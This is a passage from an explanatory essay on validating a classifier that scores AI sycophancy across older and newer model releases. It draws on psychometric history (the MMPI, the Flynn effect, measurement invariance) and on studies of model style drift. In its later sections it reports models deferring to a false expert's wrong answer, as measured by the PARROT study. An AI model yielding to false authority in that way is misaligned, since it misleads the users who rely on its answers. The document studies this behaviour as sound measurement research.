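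The team could directly measure how often irrelevant metrics pass. *The Crud Factor*, an interactive web demonstration, contrasts two tests: a classical significance test, which compares an effect with zero, and a "crud-aware" test, which compares it with the background level of correlation. For the classifier, the team might calculate thirty features that nobody regards as sycophancy, such as commas per sentence or the share of answers that mention a place name. It would choose a predicted direction for each in advance and count how many separate the eras as well as the classifier does. If twelve of the thirty do, 0.4 is a better estimate than 0.8 for the chance that an irrelevant metric passes, and a pass would raise the team's confidence from 50% to 69%.

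Predicting the size of the gap also makes the test harder to pass by luck. Meehl (1967) pointed out that more precise measurement makes the test harder for a physics theory that predicts a number, but gives a psychological theory that predicts only a direction "an easier hurdle". A team that predicts a d between 1.2 and 1.6 for its sycophancy metric is more likely to be wrong than one that predicts any positive gap. The narrower prediction would rule out many irrelevant features, but not instrument B, which has the same d as A.

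### The causal account of validity

Some theorists think that accumulating correlations and group differences is the wrong way to validate a test. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They conclude that validation research should study how the attribute affects the score, instead of how it relates to other attributes.

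Their definition requires that, in the score equation, T is real and a is not zero. Instrument B fails because changing the trait would leave its scores unchanged. B therefore does not measure sycophancy, however well it separates the eras. To apply the definition, the team has to examine how the classifier reaches its scores.

Instruments A and C both satisfy the definition, although half of C's non-random variance within an era comes from style. A defender of the causal account can say that whether a test measures something is a separate question from how well it does so, but the team needs to answer both. Meehl writes that tests have "a validity and multiple invalidities", and describes a test with a reliability of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.40 with the trait. The trait explains 16% of the variance in its scores. On the usual reading of reliability, 80% of the variance is repeatable,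 so four-fifths of what the test measures consistently is something other than the trait. (Meehl also squares the reliability, and gets three-quarters.) Psychologists often call such a test valid and no longer mention the other things it measures.

Freiesleben's objection is to the requirement that the attribute exists. He considers it unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble people who have it. He considers three ways to rescue the causal account:

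- Researchers could look for the attribute inside the model. But in Freiesleben's view, work of this kind has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and not for anything as broad as reasoning.
- They could stop attributing capabilities to models. He thinks this too restrictive, because such language helps people to describe and predict what models do.
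- They could identify a capability with the behaviour itself. But one behaviour doesn't usually cause another, so the account would lose its causal content.

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, a web of expected relations among traits and observations. Reasoning, for example, should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Scores that fit the whole pattern support the benchmark. Borsboom and colleagues reject this kind of evidence, and Freiesleben quotes their objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." He answers that if a causal structure exists, it will normally produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition.

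The three instruments suggest a problem for the network approach. Freiesleben's procedure calculates correlations across all the models on a leaderboard, which may come from several eras. Across pooled eras, instrument B correlates 0.41 with a trait it doesn't measure, and it would also correlate with anything else that changed over the same period. A network can reveal that B doesn't measure the trait only if it includes enough pairs of measures that should not correlate, or if the researchers calculate the correlations within each era.

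The dispute over whether models have real traits matters less for a sycophancy classifier than for a reasoning benchmark, because the classifier scores text. Researchers can test whether adding flattery to an answer raises its score without deciding what, if anything, inside the model corresponds to sycophancy. That test covers only scoring, the first inference in Kane's chain. Researchers need separate evidence for the later inferences, from responses to models, but they need not assume a hidden attribute behind the behaviour.

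### Why thousands of responses do not replace models

Extra answers from each model help to pin down the average score of the models in the sample, but a claim about an era depends on how much the models differ from one another. With k models and m responses from each, the variance of an era's average score is

(variance between models) / k + (variance between responses) / (k × m)

Increasing m reduces only the second term. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between models and 20 points between responses from the same model, and the team has six models from each era. With 100 responses per model, the standard error of an era's average is 4.16 points. With 10,000 it is 4.08, and more responses cannot reduce it below that. If the team wrongly treated an era's 60,000 responses as independent, it would calculate a standard error of 0.09, about 45 times too small.

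A permutation test on the models avoids this mistake. Suppose all six older models score higher than all six newer ones. If the era made no difference, each of the 924 ways to choose six models out of twelve would be equally likely to be the "older" group. Only one contains the six highest scorers, so the one-sided p-value is 1/924, or about 0.001.

This calculation still assumes that the twelve models are independent. Suppose they come from three developers, each with two older and two newer models. A developer is likely to reuse data, training methods and house style from one model to the next, so its second model may add little information. If the developers are the independent units, the team has only three comparisons of old with new. Each would go in the predicted direction half the time by chance, so even perfect separation gives a p-value of (1/2)³, or 1/8, which is above the conventional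 0.05 threshold. To get below it, the team would need at least five developers, all showing the predicted drop, which would give a p-value of 1/32.

The right figure probably lies between 1/924 and 1/8, depending on how similar models from the same developer are. It could be higher than 1/8, because the developers are not fully independent either. A larger and more varied set of developers would make chance a less likely explanation for the gap, but would not rule out an industry-wide change in style.

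## Human tests that compared generations or contrasted groups

Psychologists built a famous questionnaire by keeping whichever items separated patients from healthy people. They also compared the test scores of people born decades apart. In both cases the groups differed in more than the trait being measured, and later research shows that this caused considerable trouble.

### How the MMPI's authors chose its items

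The questionnaire is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), the source of Meehl's example about men and women. It was a reaction against inventories that relied on their writers' judgement. The textbook chapter *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF* describes one of these, the Bernreuter Personality Inventory of 1933. Bernreuter decided by reasoning which answers were neurotic, and did not check them against neurotic patients. When other researchers did, they found that 69% of a normal sample said they were critical of others, compared with 32% of neurotic patients.

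Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley collected more than 1,000 statements from psychiatric textbooks, older inventories and clinical experience, and cut them to 504. They put a statement in a scale if patients with the relevant diagnosis answered it differently from other people, whether or not anyone could explain why. Psychologists call this method empirical keying.

Their first scale was for hypochondriasis, excessive worry about one's health. They chose 50 patients who had hypochondriasis with no complicating disorder and compared them with several other groups.

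| Comparison group | Size | What it helped to check |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and relatives of hospital patients | 724 | Whether the item separates patients from the general population |
| High-school graduates seeking advice about college | 265 | Age, education and social class |
| Skilled workers on public works projects | 265 | Age, education and social class |
| Patients with physical illnesses | 254 | Real bodily symptoms |
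| General psychiatric patients | 221 | Other mental disorders |

An item passed if the two groups' rates of answering "true" differed by at least twice the standard error of the difference, that is, if z was at least 2 in either direction:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(pq(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, p is the rate in both groups combined, and q is 1 − p. In one of the chapter's examples, 81% of 262 normal people answered "true" to an item about being in good health most of the time, compared with 34% of the 50 patients, so z is nearly 7 and the item passes. For an item about frequent headaches, the rates were 4% and 10%, so z is about 1.9 in size, just short of the threshold. (The chapter gives 0.6, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) With twice as many people and the same percentages, the headache item would have passed.

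If all 504 items had been irrelevant, about 23 would have passed a single comparison by chance. Adding more comparison groups would not have removed all of these, because the same 50 patients were on one side of every comparison. Any quirk they happened to share that was unrelated to hypochondriasis could have shown up each time. Testing the items on a new sample of patients is the best protection against this.

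Many of the psychiatric patients scored high on the first version of the scale, which had 55 items, although staff had seen no hypochondriasis in them. Hathaway and McKinley took 50 such patients, found the items on which they differed from the hypochondriacs, and used those items to subtract points. The corrected scale separated the groups better when they cross-validated it. The physically ill patients also scored more like healthy people than like hypochondriacs, which is good evidence that the scale did not merely count symptoms.

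Empirical keying limits what a score can mean. According to the chapter, clinicians should not conclude that someone with a high score is hypochondriacal. The score shows only that the person answers as those 50 patients did, and researchers have to find out separately what else is true of such people. This is partly why psychologists often refer to the scales by number.

The sycophancy team would be using the same method if it trained its classifier to tell 2024 answers from 2026 answers. A high score would then mean that an answer resembles those of a 2024 model, and a known-groups test comparing answers from the two years would show only that the training had worked.

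### Items with no visible link to the diagnosis

Because Hathaway and McKinley largely ignored content, some items had no obvious connection with the disorder. In 1946 Wiener and Harmon divided several of the scales into "obvious" and "subtle" items. Subtle items appealed to clinicians because a patient who can't tell what an item measures should find it hard to fake the answer. But an item can look unrelated to a disorder because it is unrelated, and got into the scale by chance or because the groups differed in some other way.

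In *Validity of the MMPI Subtle Items*, Hollrah, Schlottmann and colleagues (1995) reviewed the research on these items. They did not find strong support for them, but conflicting results and weak methods prevented a firm conclusion. They wanted more evidence before anyone removed the items.

Some of the evidence in favour comes from *Treatment Correlates of the MMPI Subtle and Obvious Scores*, by Scott, Schlottmann and colleagues. Several subtle subscales helped to predict aspects of the course and outcome of treatment, beyond what the obvious items predicted. But the study had only 25 clients, and with several subscales and several outcomes, some successes are likely by chance.

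Hollrah and colleagues also discuss the "paradoxical effect", in which people who try to appear ill get lower scores on subtle items, and people who try to appear healthy get higher ones. Researchers can look for it by testing the same people twice. Mihura, Schlottmann and Scott (2000), in *Are the MMPI subtle subscales subtle measures of their scales?*, had forty outpatients answer normally and then fake either good or bad health. The effect counts against the idea that subtle items are just harder to fake, because faking should then leave scores roughly unchanged.

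For a sycophancy classifier, a preference for bullet points would be a subtle item. It might reflect a real connection between formatting and flattery, or only the habits of the models in the training data. Before keeping it, the team should require separate evidence, such as a finding that bullet points predict human ratings of sycophancy among models from a single era.

### Why the comparison group had to change

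The 724 friends and relatives, all white Minnesotans aged 16 to 55 in the late 1930s, served as the reference group for over 50 years. A clinician who told a patient in 1985 that a score was unusually high was therefore comparing the patient with that group.

In 1983, researchers tested a new sample of healthy people with demographics similar to the original group's and found that their average scores were higher too, especially among the young. The publishers released a revised test, the MMPI-2, in 1989. Its reference sample includes American minorities, according to Pearson, which sells the test. Ben-Porath and Tellegen (2020) document the current edition, the MMPI-3, in its *Technical Manual*.

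A new reference group corrects the standard for what counts as a high score, but doesn't show why scores rose. The MMPI-2 also kept most of the original items, and replacing the reference group didn't show whether those items still measured the same things.

### The Flynn effect

Intelligence tests present the same difficulty on a larger scale. Average scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a rise called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who did much to document it. Each update to a test hides the rise, because publishers set the average of a new sample to 100. The main Wechsler test for children dates from 1949 and had new editions in 1974, 1991, 2003 and 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*. Researchers can recover the change by giving the same people an old edition and a new one. If the group averages 100 on the new norms but 106 on the old, the norms have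 shifted by six points.

This shows that performance changed. Whether people became more intelligent depends on whether the test measures intelligence in the same way in each generation, a property called measurement invariance.

### A formal definition of measurement invariance

Let X be a person's scores on the parts of a test, T the trait, and g the group. The test is measurement invariant if

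f(X | T, g) = f(X | T)

where f is the probability distribution of the scores. Once we know someone's level of the trait, learning their generation tells us nothing more about how they are likely to score. This is stricter than requiring equal expected scores, because the spread of the scores has to match as well.

Researchers usually test invariance with a factor model, which treats each subtest as partly reflecting a trait that they can't observe directly. For subtest i,

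Xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢT + eᵢ

The intercept τᵢ is the expected score when T is zero, the loading λᵢ is the increase in the score for each unit of the trait, and eᵢ is what remains. Researchers fit the model to both groups and require more and more of it to be equal:

| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subtests reflect which traits | Comparing the general structure |
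| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing how the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Comparing the groups' average trait levels |
| Strict | The variances of eᵢ as well | Attributing all group differences in these means and variances to the trait |

If the loadings are equal, the gap between two generations on a subtest is

gapᵢ = (difference in τᵢ) + λᵢ × (difference in average T)

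Separating the two terms requires more than one subtest. When there are several, the second term must vary across them in proportion to their loadings, because it comes from a single change in the trait.

Suppose four subtests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the newer generation scores higher by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.90. A rise of 0.5 in the trait predicts the first three gains exactly, but only 0.25 of the fourth. The remaining 0.65 is a difference in intercepts. The trait accounts for 0.33 of the average gain of 0.49, so attributing the whole gain to the trait overstates the trait's rise by 50%.

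### What Wicherts and colleagues found

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this reasoning to the Flynn effect. They had original Dutch data from three tests: the Wechsler adult scale (1967 to 1999), the Differential Aptitude Test (1984 to 1995) and the RAKIT, a children's test (1982 to 1993). They also reanalysed two published datasets, from Estonia and Denmark. They used multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which fits factor models to the different generations together.

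Wicherts and colleagues found that invariance did not hold across generations. Only some subtests showed uniform bias, which means that people in one generation score higher by a constant amount than people in another with the same level of the trait. The extra 0.65 on the fourth subtest in the example is uniform bias. Better schooling in one skill or greater familiarity with one type of question could produce such a bias.

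The result shows that the rise in total scores is not a reliable measure of any change in intelligence, because a common trait can't explain the whole pattern of gains. Intelligence may still have changed. The tests are still useful for comparing two people of the same age who took the same test, because a uniform bias adds the same amount to everyone in a generation and so cancels out.

Passing the invariance test would not have proved that the trait had risen either. An outside influence that raised every subtest score in proportion to its loading would produce the same data as a rise in the trait. In the sycophancy case, a general shift towards shorter answers might lower the scores for praise, agreement and deference in proportion to their loadings, which would look like a fall in sycophancy.

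### Seventy years of American students

Twenge, Gentile and colleagues (2010), in *Birth cohort increases in psychopathology among young Americans, 1938–2007*, compared generations' scores on the MMPI. They gathered average scores from 117 samples totalling 63,706 college students and from 14 samples of high-school students. To get an effect size, they multiplied the yearly change in the college averages by 69 years and divided the result by the standard deviation among individuals.

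The average d was 1.05 across eight clinical scales and a scale of unusual responses. By the earlier conversion, a random student from 2007 would outscore a random student from 1938 about 77% of the time. In 1938, between 1% and 5% of students scored above the usual cut-off for a disorder on any given clinical scale. Twenge and colleagues estimate that by 2007, 31% to 40% scored above it on the scale for hypomania, a state of unusual energy and excitement.

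They argue that young people's mental health really declined, and consider two main alternatives. One is that the college population changed. High-school students' scores also rose, which counts against this, but all the high-school data from before 1985 came from a single dataset collected in Minnesota around 1950.

The other possible explanation is that recent students were more willing to admit to symptoms. The MMPI's L scale measures claims of improbable virtue, and its K scale measures defensiveness. Scores on K fell by 0.81 standard deviations, so students did become less guarded. But controlling for L and K reduced the rise in depression scores only from 0.81 to 0.73. It reduced the rise in scores for psychasthenia, an old term for anxious and obsessive worry, from 0.98 to 0.66.

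This is a serious attempt to address the problem, but it relies on L and K working the same way in each generation. Meehl and Hathaway built most of K in the 1940s by comparing the general population with 50 patients whose profiles looked normal despite their diagnoses. K is therefore an empirically keyed scale, and what it measures sixty years later is just as uncertain. Twenge and colleagues accept that if symptoms have become socially acceptable, L and K may not fully capture people's greater willingness to report them.

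Other evidence is mixed. Twenge and colleagues cite a review of 26 studies that found no increase in depression among children and adolescents over 30 years, and suggest that the rise may not appear until adolescence. Their own results for the MMPI-2 alone, from 1989 to 2005, are also uneven. Depression scores rose faster per year than on the original test, but scores on the schizophrenia scale hardly changed and those on the psychasthenia scale fell slightly.

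They also link the rise to materialism and divorce, because scores were higher in years when more students wanted to be well off and divorce was more common. As with instrument B, though, any two quantities that rise over the same decades will correlate.

Their defence of the MMPI is weaker. They write that one could argue the scales are "demonstrably valid because they do reflect the pronounced changes in American culture". But this argument is partly circular, because the scores are a large part of their evidence that students' mental health changed. Averages from published studies can't resolve the dispute, because testing for invariance also requires data on how the items or scales relate to one another within each generation.

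### In defence of group comparisons

Despite these faults, comparing groups produced a more useful test than reasoning alone had. The MMPI became the most widely used inventory of its kind, and Twenge and colleagues report that its depression scale correlates very highly with a separate questionnaire, the Beck Depression Inventory. Bernreuter skipped the group comparison, and his inventory fell out of use after criticism. A team that writes a scoring guide for sycophancy from intuition could make the same mistake, and comparing groups might catch it.

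Group comparisons alone were not enough to validate a test. For their 1935 Temperament Scale, Humm and Wadsworth kept only the items that separated known groups, about one in four of those they wrote. Critics later found that satisfactory and problem employees had similar profiles and that new data did not match the published results. Research on the scale had stopped by the mid-1950s.

A test that fails full invariance may still allow some comparisons between groups. Under partial invariance, researchers let the intercepts of the biased subtests differ between groups and estimate the change in the trait from the other subtests. In the four-subtest example, they would let the fourth intercept differ and recover the rise of 0.5. This requires knowing which subtests are unbiased. The same gains would fit a rise of 1.8 in the trait with the first three subtests biased downwards. Researchers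 usually prefer the explanation with fewer biased subtests. That is reasonable when the causes of bias are separate, but risky when one cause could affect most of the test.

Some political scientists think researchers rely too much on invariance tests, since useful measures of cultural differences between countries often fail them. They would rather check whether a measure correlates as expected with other differences between countries. Defenders of invariance testing reply that anyone who relies on those correlations is already assuming that the scores are comparable.

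### What carries over to model releases

The sycophancy team could also use several comparison groups, as Hathaway and McKinley did. It could look for 2024 models that users considered blunt, and check that the classifier doesn't give them high scores merely for writing like other 2024 models. These models would serve the same purpose as the psychiatric patients did for the hypochondriasis scale.

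The history of the MMPI's reference group is relevant to release thresholds. If a company sets its threshold at the average score of 2024 models, the threshold will mean something different once most models score far below it. The company could publish scores against both the old and new reference groups, so that updating the norms doesn't hide a trend.

The team can also use the reasoning behind invariance. If praise scores fall sharply between eras while agreement and deference scores barely change, an overall decline in sycophancy explains the pattern poorly. But the team cannot fit the factor model itself with only a handful of releases, even if it collects more responses from each one.

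Rerunning models is especially useful for comparing eras. Nobody can ask the students of 1938 to answer a questionnaire with modern wording, or to answer anonymously to see whether they admit to more symptoms. But if a 2024 model is still available, the team can give it and the 2026 models new prompts, repeat the old ones, ask for plain prose without headings, and see how much of the gap remains. Developers do withdraw old models, so a team that expects to make such comparisons should run them, or secure a copy of the model, while it can.

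## What comparisons of older and newer model releases show

Researchers have given the same prompts to older and newer models, some to study the models' writing and others to score their behaviour. The studies of writing give some idea of how easily a feature unrelated to sycophancy can distinguish older models from newer ones.

### How writing changed between 2024 and 2026

Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, compared essays by six models from 2024 with essays by six models from 2026. The older essays came from a public collection on climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation. The researchers gave the newer models the same prompts, matched the original settings as closely as they could, and collected up to 1,000 essays per topic from each model.

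Their main analysis used only the essays on health misinformation. They removed the formatting symbols, cut each model's text into samples of 10,000 words, and counted the 150 most frequent words in each sample. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of word counts that varies most across the samples, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The analysis did not use release dates.

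The first component accounted for 37.6% of the variation and largely separated the 2024 group from the 2026 group. All six 2024 models had positive averages on it, and five of the six 2026 models had negative ones. The exception was Mistral Nemo, which Rudnicka and Juzek had put in the 2026 group as the successor to Mistral 7B. It came out in mid-2024, so its position fits its release date better than its group. The second component accounted for 11.6% of the variation and did not separate the two groups.

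They also checked whether the split came from running the models at different times and with different software. They reran the old Mistral 7B twice, and the new essays averaged 8.05 and 7.93 on the first component, compared with 8.27 for the originals. Five of the newer models scored below −2, so the choice of model matters far more than the date of the run.

The newer essays used words such as "because", "truth", "real", "not" and "but" more often, while the older ones favoured "individuals", "professionals", "informed" and "promote". Rudnicka and Juzek describe the newer style as direct and argumentative and the older one as formal and hedged. A sycophancy classifier could easily classify argumentative prose as a willingness to disagree with the user. It might therefore score the newer essays as less sycophantic, even though a model has little chance to flatter anyone in an essay on health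 misinformation.

Cruder features would also do well in a known-groups test. The table below uses the published figures for the health essays, and its AUCs cover all 36 pairings of an older model with a newer one.

| Feature | 2024 models | 2026 models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 5.28 to 10.79 | −11.34 to 4.59 | 1.00 |
| Negative contractions ("don't", "isn't") per million words, average | 97 | 3,139 | 0.97 |
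| Words in all essays, average per model | 563,000 | 896,000 | 0.86 |
| All contractions per million words, average | 2,792 | 8,014 | 0.64 |

The first component separates the groups completely even when Nemo is counted among the 2026 models, because Nemo's score of 4.59 is below the lowest 2024 score. Counting only negative contractions would put 35 of the 36 pairs in the right order. Counting only words would order 31 correctly, for an AUC of 0.86, which is higher than the hypothetical sycophancy classifier's 0.81.

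Other habits vary more within an era than between eras. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612 contractions per million words and GPT-5.4 Mini used 1,236, although both belong to the 2026 group. Gemini 3 Flash used few contractions, mostly negative ones, whereas nearly every other model more often used forms such as "it's" and "that's". Across all four topics, 46% of Claude Haiku 4.5's essays opened with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5.4 Mini's. Disclaimers became more common in Anthropic's models and much rarer in OpenAI's. If a sycophancy metric is affected by disclaimers, the apparent trend will depend on which developers are in the sample.

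Some of the differences could affect a metric through unexpected technical details. The models used several different characters as apostrophes, and Rudnicka and Juzek's searches missed contractions until they allowed for eight such characters. They also measured lexical diversity as the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. GPT-3.5 scored highest, mainly because its essays were short and short texts repeat fewer words.

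The word-frequency and contraction results cover a single topic, and the mix of developers differs between the two groups. Meta supplied two of the 2024 models and none of the 2026 ones. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral appear in both groups. The newer models from all three moved in the same direction on the first component, so the change in developers probably does not explain the whole shift, though three developers is a small sample.

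Rudnicka and Juzek do not claim to know why style changed, but they suggest that several developers may buy training text from the same suppliers, so a change in the supply would affect all their models at once.

### Recognising a model from its text

A classifier can also tell apart models from the same era. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

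To find out what gave the models away, they altered the responses in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text masked | 73.1% |
| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
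| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

The pattern of headings, lists and bold text alone was enough to identify the model about three times in four. Paraphrasing and translation change the wording but mostly keep the choice of points, their order and the amount of detail, which were still distinctive. Accuracy fell furthest after summarising, which also removes much of the detail, but it stayed well above 20%.

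These results suggest that having another model rewrite the responses may not remove their style. But some of what survives rewriting may be behaviour that a metric should detect. If a model habitually agrees with its users, its responses will still agree with them after translation into Chinese. Sun and colleagues also retrained the classifier each time, so the figures show how much information remained in the text. They do not show whether a classifier trained on the original wording would still work.

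In another test, with four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary responses, 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when it asked for plain text without lists or bold type. The models generally followed these instructions, so controlling length and format removed the most visible differences but left most of the distinguishing information.

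If a team trains its classifier on responses from a dozen releases, labelled by era, the classifier could learn to recognise each release without learning anything about the eras, let alone about sycophancy. It would still do well on new responses from those twelve models. To detect the problem, the team would have to test it on releases that were absent from the training data.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that comparisons within one model family involve less irrelevant variation, although these four models differed in size, not generation.

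Sun and colleagues also found a way for style to spread between developers. They trained two base models, one from Meta and one from Google, on the same set of conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time before this training but only 59.8% afterwards, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, a classifier trained without Grok's responses attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Together, these results make an industry-wide change in style more plausible, though neither proves that developers copied one another's output.

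### When formatting counts as behaviour

An older study shows how a change in formatting can reverse the result of a comparison. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was a set of 50 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They sent each response straight to the site, which accepted it if it was valid code that passed the tests.

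| Code that passed | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, response as written | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, non-code text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, response as written | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, non-code text removed | 46% | 48% |

The June version of GPT-4 had begun to put three quotation marks before and after its code, probably so that chat windows would display it neatly, and the site could not run the result. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4's apparent fall from 52% to 10% became an improvement of 18 points. The fall is too large to be sampling error, but the improvement is uncertain. With only 50 problems, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 37 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

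The right comparison depends on the trait being measured. The prompt had asked for code only, so the June version did follow instructions less well, which was a real problem for any developer whose software relied on clean code. But the unprocessed score was a badly misleading measure of the ability to write working programs. A metric's name is not enough to tell which trait it measures, since "code generation" could describe either.

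Formatting can also favour the newer model. GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June on a task that required looking up facts in Wikipedia through a separate program. In an example that Chen and colleagues examined, the March version found the right answer but did not write it in the form the program expected, so the program returned an error. At least part of the rise therefore came from the model's format matching the software better.

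The study's best-known result, reported in its first version, was that GPT-4 had become far worse at saying whether a number was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "composite". The March version had therefore scored higher on the original test because its usual guess was correct for primes. They considered all the models equally bad at the task.

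Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version scored close to chance because it called almost every number composite, but the March version did clearly better than chance, which seems to contradict the critique.

The choice of composite numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, to prevent easy answers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composite numbers have such a factor. Many of these are even or end in 5, and the March version could recognise those as composite. It could therefore reject the easy composites and guess "prime" for the rest, which would score well on Chen and colleagues' set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

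Much of the drop also depended on how the two versions answered. Chen and colleagues had asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version wrote an average of 638 characters and the June version wrote about four, usually just "yes" or "no" in brackets. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to about 9.

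Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows the main training run, can change what a model does without much effect on what it can do. Sycophancy concerns what models do, so a sycophancy metric should respond to such changes. The difficulty is that fine-tuning can change reasoning, formatting and deference all at once.

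### Yielding to a false expert

In a more recent comparison, style could affect the results much less. *PARROT*, a paper by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni for the 2026 MLSys conference, tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. It asked each question twice, the second time adding a claim by a supposed expert that a particular wrong option was correct. For a medical question, the expert was described as an experienced physician.

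The follow rate, the share of questions on which the model then chose the expert's wrong option, was 80% for GPT-4 and 4% for GPT-5. The score depends on which option the model selects, so a model cannot improve it by writing shorter sentences or dropping bullet points. Asking each question with and without the claim also gives every model its own baseline. Style drift is therefore unlikely to explain a gap this large.

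GPT-4 and GPT-5 also differ in accuracy. Without the expert's claim, GPT-4 answered 72% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 92%. This affects the follow rate because deferring to an expert is more reasonable when a model's own answer is uncertain. Also, a model whose answers didn't depend on the expert's claim would still seem to follow it whenever the model's own mistake matched the claim.

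Çelebi and colleagues sorted the responses by whether the first answer was right and whether the model changed it, so both effects can be checked. The fourth column below counts only cases where a model switched from another option to the expert's. The last column counts the same switches, but only on questions the model first answered correctly.

| Model | Correct without the claim | Follow rate | Switched to the expert's option | Switched after a correct first answer |
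|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57% | 61% | 48% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 80% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 18% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 16% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 62% | 56% | 42% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

GPT-5 chose the expert's wrong option 47 times, but in 35 of those cases it had already chosen that option before hearing from the expert. The same was true in more than half of GPT-4o mini's cases. The follow rate therefore includes ordinary mistakes, which makes less accurate models look more compliant than they are. This could matter a good deal when comparing models that both resist well.

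Baseline accuracy does not explain the difference in follow rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Among questions that each model first answered correctly, GPT-4 then adopted the false claim on 698 of 939 and GPT-5 on 7 of 1,201. Baseline accuracy also fails to predict the follow rate in some other cases. GPT-4o mini was less accurate than GPT-4 but adopted false claims much less often, and in international law GPT-4 adopted the false claim 94% of the time despite a baseline accuracy of 85%.

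Resistance also does not simply increase with release date. GPT-4 followed the expert more often than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did. GPT-4.1 nano, released at the same time as GPT-4.1, followed the expert more than five times as often. Across the 22 models, smaller ones usually followed the expert more than larger ones from the same family. A team that compared small older models with large newer ones would find a big difference between the two groups, but part of it would be due to model size.

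Reasoning before answering may be another part of the explanation. xAI's Grok 4 Fast had a follow rate of 8% in the variant that reasons first and 33% in the variant that does not. On questions they first answered correctly, the variants gave way 4% and 23% of the time, respectively. Both belong to the same generation, so a change between generations cannot explain the difference. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, unlike GPT-4. Some of the questions may also have been in the newer models' training data, since the collection dates from 2021.

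A model that resists a false expert because it works out the answer is less likely to yield, so someone who only wants to know how often models yield can accept the result. Someone who wants to credit the result to training against sycophancy would need to rule out better knowledge and reasoning as the cause. The explanation also affects how far the result extends, because a model that resists because it knows the answer may yield more often on questions it can't answer.

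Çelebi and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the same 100 difficult science questions to answer in their own words. The follow rates were 63%, 27% and 14%, and baseline accuracy was 18%, 45% and 58%. The models ranked in the same order as on the multiple-choice questions, which is encouraging, but GPT-5 was much more compliant than it was on those questions. The sample is small, and an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the open-ended answers.

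Çelebi and colleagues also compared two small Qwen3.5 models before and after the later stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant. This holds the main training run constant, which a comparison between generations cannot do. The follow rate fell by 13 percentage points for the smaller model and by 27 for the larger one. Accuracy also rose, by 3 and 11 points, so deference was not the only thing that changed, even in this comparison. They note that the comparison also cannot show which stage of the later training was responsible.

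For the sycophancy team, *PARROT* is more useful as evidence about models than as a check on a metric. It is evidence that GPT-5 gives in less than GPT-4 on factual questions, but not that GPT-5 praises users less.

### Sycophancy scores in developers' own reports

Developers now publish comparisons much like the team's hypothetical test, in which an automated grader scores successive releases for sycophancy. They usually present the result as a finding about the models, not as a validation of the grader. The same difference in scores cannot both show that the models differ in sycophancy and validate the grader, because each conclusion assumes the other.

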